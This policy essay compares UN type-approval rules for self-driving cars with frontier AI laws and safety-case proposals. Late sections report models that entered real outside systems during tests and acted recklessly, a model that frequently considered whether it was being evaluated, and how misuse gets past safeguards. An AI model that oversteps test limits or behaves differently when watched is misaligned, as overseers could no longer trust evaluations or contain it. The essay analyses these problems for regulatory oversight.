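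Letting outsiders see how ChatGPT answered people in crisis would probably have changed the product more than its popularity. OpenAI designed and scored its own test of its hardest mental health conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard only 27% of the time, and the version released by October met it 92% of the time. Clinicians who compared the newer model with GPT-4o saw a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, OpenAI made substantial progress within about two months, nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT. Outsiders could have demanded that work much earlier if they had been able to see the chatbot's answers.

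## Driverless-car approval as a model for frontier AI rules

In much of the world, makers of driverless cars will soon have to show outsiders the kind of evidence that OpenAI mostly kept to itself. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum in Geneva that writes vehicle rules adopted the first global requirements for self-driving cars. A maker must explain why its system is safe, let others check the explanation, and report how the cars perform in use. No law requires as much of frontier AI developers, though the head of one has asked Congress for rules that would be stricter in some respects.

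### What the UN adopted

The forum adopted the requirements twice because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical content but falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The vote on Regulation 185 was unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Twelve parties voted for Regulation 26 and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

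Both texts apply to cars at Level 3 and above. Driver assistance comes under other rules, such as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The maker of a self-driving system must provide:

- A safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards, dealing with them and learning from failures. It covers development, production and use, and auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
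- A description of the conditions in which the car may drive itself, including areas, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting.
- Results from simulations, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulator is realistic enough to rely on.
- A safety case.
- Monitoring in service. The maker investigates and reports dangerous events, and the car records data about its automated driving.

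The safety case connects the other evidence. For example, a maker might claim that its car avoids children who run out from between parked cars. It could argue that the car slows down wherever parked cars block its view, so that it can always stop in time. Its evidence might be braking measurements from a track, thousands of simulated children running at different speeds, and records from real streets. An assessor could ask whether the simulator includes wet leaves on the road. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

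Neither text sets a maximum crash rate. The system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that benchmark. The benchmark they choose could decide whether a car passes. Waymo compares its cars with drivers in general, including drunk ones. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, a car that crashed 40% less often than average would still crash more often than they do.

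According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum deliberately relied more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass marks. A fixed test is easier to apply equally to every company, but engineers can design a car to pass it, and it goes out of date. Safety cases can adapt to new technology, provided that the authority employs people who can find flaws in them.

In October, Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end driving systems need requirements of their own, because investigators may struggle to see how a single neural network made a decision or what caused a crash (GlobalAutoRegs). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the first UN global regulations on automated driving systems but considers them a beginning, and expects the "true test" to come from experience on the road (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

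### One text for two legal systems

The two regulations set the same technical requirements but let each country decide who enforces them. In a type-approval country that applies Regulation 185, an authority reviews the safety case before the maker may sell the car. Other countries that apply it then accept the approval without repeating the review. Under the companion regulation, a country may assign the review to a designated assessor instead, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

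The companion regulation binds a country only once it is written into that country's law. The United States voted for it, so the government must start a domestic process and notify the forum if it cannot adopt the rules (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but a safety case depends on judgement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and roadworks, and is taking comments until July 2027.

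In July 2026, China published a compulsory national standard that draws on the UN text but is more detailed. It applies to new vehicle models from July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. That is unlikely because the vote for it was unanimous, so the regulation should apply from the end of January 2027.

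François Guichard, the secretary of the UN group that drafted the rules, gave them too much credit when he said they "break that deadlock" after a decade of failed predictions of widespread automated driving, as reported in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). By the time of the vote, Waymo had been carrying the public around Phoenix in driverless cars for almost six years, and American and Chinese robotaxi fleets together had reached 8,000 cars by the end of 2025. The EU had had its own approval rules for driverless cars since August 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but no fleet on Waymo's scale.

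The UN rules are more likely to help companies that already have a working car. A maker will be able to use one approval in many countries. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to suit cars without a steering wheel or pedals, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Governments could study years of driverless operation, including its failures, before they wrote the vehicle rules. But to prevent a catastrophe with a frontier AI model, a government has to write its rules before it has comparable experience.

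### What the law requires of frontier developers

At the end of 2026, neither the EU nor any American state requires developers to get general approval before releasing a frontier model. China requires registration for public chatbots, but mainly tests their answers about politics and discrimination. The American and European laws rely on disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the most of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law also protects whistleblowers.

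New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

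The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after launch.

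| Rules | Approval before release | Disclosure | Outside audit | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | Safety case, to the authority | Yes | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | No | Public framework and model reports | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Public framework | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Public framework | Yearly from 2028 | Yes |
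| EU AI Act | No | Technical documentation, and a public summary of training data | No general duty | Without undue delay |

A voluntary EU code sets more precise deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Developers who sign it also promise to send the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model. This resembles submitting a safety case, except that the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's answer.

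The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law. When the Commission writes new rules for vehicle approval, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, but those requirements do not apply directly to carmakers. So if a car has a pedestrian detector and a voice assistant, the detector comes under vehicle law, while the developer of the assistant's language model has duties under the AI Act.

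Penalties differ widely. New York can fine a company $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the largest. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the law that followed, requires companies to describe their precautions but doesn't give the state the power to decide whether those precautions are good enough.

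### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to create such a power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The UN's driverless-car rules took about ten years. Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading AI developers' software.

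Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation in November. They include:

- mandatory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories;
- government power to block training that is too risky;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The assessments and outside tests resemble the UN's safety case and audits. The power to block training goes further than Regulation 185, which controls a car's entry to the market but not its development. California's permits for driverless testing are a closer precedent, because a company needs one long before it has a product to sell.

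The waiting period has no real equivalent in cars, since a finished car does not design its successor. Its cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If researchers work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days costs them:

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With a 75-day wait and a model that makes research 50% faster, the developer loses 25 days. If the model triples the speed of research, it loses 50 days. The rule therefore sets the developer back most when the new model is most powerful, which is also when outsiders have the strongest reason to examine it first. Sixty days would be short compared with the Dutch authority's 18 months of testing on Tesla's system, but far longer than the week or less that OpenAI reportedly spent on safety tests for GPT-4o.

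According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry or its leading companies have shaped to serve themselves. In October, Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill counted any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier, and he predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

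His objection to the threshold is a good one, because computing gets cheaper and smaller companies can afford a fixed number of operations every year. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. California and New York reduce this problem by adding a revenue threshold, but that could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the risk better, but a developer would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied.

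The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay in September, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains if the law keeps its rivals from catching up. But a government that could block training could also block Anthropic's, and the waiting period would delay whichever company had the strongest new model. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, responded favourably to the September essay.

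Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's role, but Sacks wants narrower rules, while Karpf wants someone outside the industry to set the pace. Congress could address Karpf's concern by having a public agency choose the tests and thresholds, whoever first suggested them. The political prospects look poor, though. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

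The UN forum could also offer carmakers an incentive that Congress cannot offer frontier developers. Carmakers want to sell the same car in many countries, so they will accept some paperwork to get an approval that other countries recognise. Frontier developers can already reach most of the world over the internet, and American approval would not open any new market to them.

### What a safety case for a frontier model would argue

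Researchers have adapted safety cases to frontier models since at least 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that a developer could use:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The model might be able to, but controls around it would prevent one.
- The model could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to cause harm.
- Other AI systems, which have earned credibility as advisers, judge the model to be safe.

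The argument from inability is the easiest to test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked it out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer first describes how someone could use the model to do serious damage, for example how a criminal with little training could attack a power company. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of that attack, and decides what tools and how many attempts the model gets. If the model fails even with good tools and many attempts, the developer can argue that it would not help the criminal much.

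Each step can go wrong. The developer may overlook an easier route to the same damage, or the testers may be worse at using the model than a determined criminal. The argument also stops working when models improve. Anthropic could no longer rely on it for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld because of its hacking abilities. A developer in that position has to argue that its controls are strong enough, for instance by showing that it can detect dangerous requests and limit access.

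The argument from trustworthiness is the hardest to support. Assessors have to judge the model by its behaviour, which may change when its actions have real consequences. A carmaker has a similar problem with an end-to-end driving network, but the network's task is narrower and its failures on the road are easier to recognise.

### Where a model differs from a car

A carmaker can state where its car will drive and exclude snow or motorways. Frontier developers sell one model to programmers, doctors and schoolchildren, and cannot list everything those people will do with it. They could write a safety case for each serious danger rather than for each use. A case about biological weapons, for example, would have to hold whether the user claimed to be a student, a novelist or a vaccine researcher.

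A low failure rate also offers less protection against deliberate misuse than against accidents. Pedestrians rarely look for movements that a car will miss, but people do look for requests that get past a model's safeguards. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend the account long before the thousandth. But a person who finds a reliable method can publish it, and others can then get through on their first attempt.

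The human benchmark used for driverless cars applies only partly to frontier AI. A developer could compare a model's medical or legal advice with a competent professional's. That comparison doesn't work for misuse, because a competent biologist could also help make a weapon. A more useful benchmark for misuse is what a person could achieve with a search engine and a textbook instead of the model. Researchers can measure the difference by giving two groups of novices harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and letting only one group use the model.

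The largest difference between driverless cars and frontier AI is in rare, severe harms, which a clean record does little to rule out. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. Waymo could demonstrate a large reduction in injuries within a few years because human drivers injure people so often.

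Car safety researchers can also learn from near misses. A European Commission paper submitted to the UN group, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, tested possible warning signs on a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance worked best. It would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. AI developers can also count warning signs, such as successful attempts to get round a safeguard, but they have no collection of catastrophes they can use to check whether those signs predict one.

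Despite these differences, some parts of the UN system would work well for frontier AI. An audit of a company's safety management can show whether its staff can stop a launch, whatever the model is for. Incident reports, reliable records and outside reviewers with the right to demand more evidence are equally useful. A safety case for a model would still expose weak assumptions, even if it could not provide the statistical confidence about injuries that Waymo's mileage now does.

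### When a check at the point of sale is too late

A frontier model can cause harm before its developer releases it. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

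A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this. The tests were a safety precaution, and a stricter release rule might lead developers to run more of them. A rule about how to test would have helped, such as one requiring an independent check that the test environment is sealed off before developers run a capable model in it.

Existing laws cover this period unevenly. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so its incidents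 probably would not have met either definition. NHTSA's crash order has a similar gap, since it covers only collisions.

Driverless-car rules also provide a precedent for controls before public release. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe happened during a test, years before the company could have sold its system. California, unlike Arizona, required a permit for such tests. A similar permit for frontier models could set conditions for dangerous tests and internal use, and leave the decision about public release until later. Amodei's proposals for evaluators inside laboratories and a power to block training also cover the period before release.

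### What a gate would cost

Delaying approval can also hurt people. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week, so a rule that took it off the road for a month would lead to roughly 50 more injury crashes if human drivers replaced those miles. Nobody can calculate the harm from delaying a frontier model so precisely, because its benefits are spread over many kinds of work. Even a short delay could do considerable harm if the model finds drug candidates faster, but not if it is only slightly better at writing emails.

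A regulator could limit this drawback by letting some people use a product early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by restricting where people may use it, as China did with its first Level 3 cars.

Compliance also costs large companies a smaller share of their revenue. If a safety case and an audit cost $10 million, that would be 2% for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The smaller company may also have to pay for computers and staff while it waits for a decision. A government could reduce large companies' advantage by paying for the tests or by exempting models that are clearly weaker than those already on sale. Mutual recognition would also help, because a small developer could prepare one safety case instead of several.

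A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such suspicion makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it does not prove that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have.

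Car regulators have already dealt with products that could detect when they were being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

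Researchers exposed the difference by fitting portable equipment to the cars and measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. To do the same for a frontier model, inspectors would need to examine samples of its real work, including work inside the company that built it. This would require access to private conversations and commercial secrets, which no current American frontier law routinely gives them.
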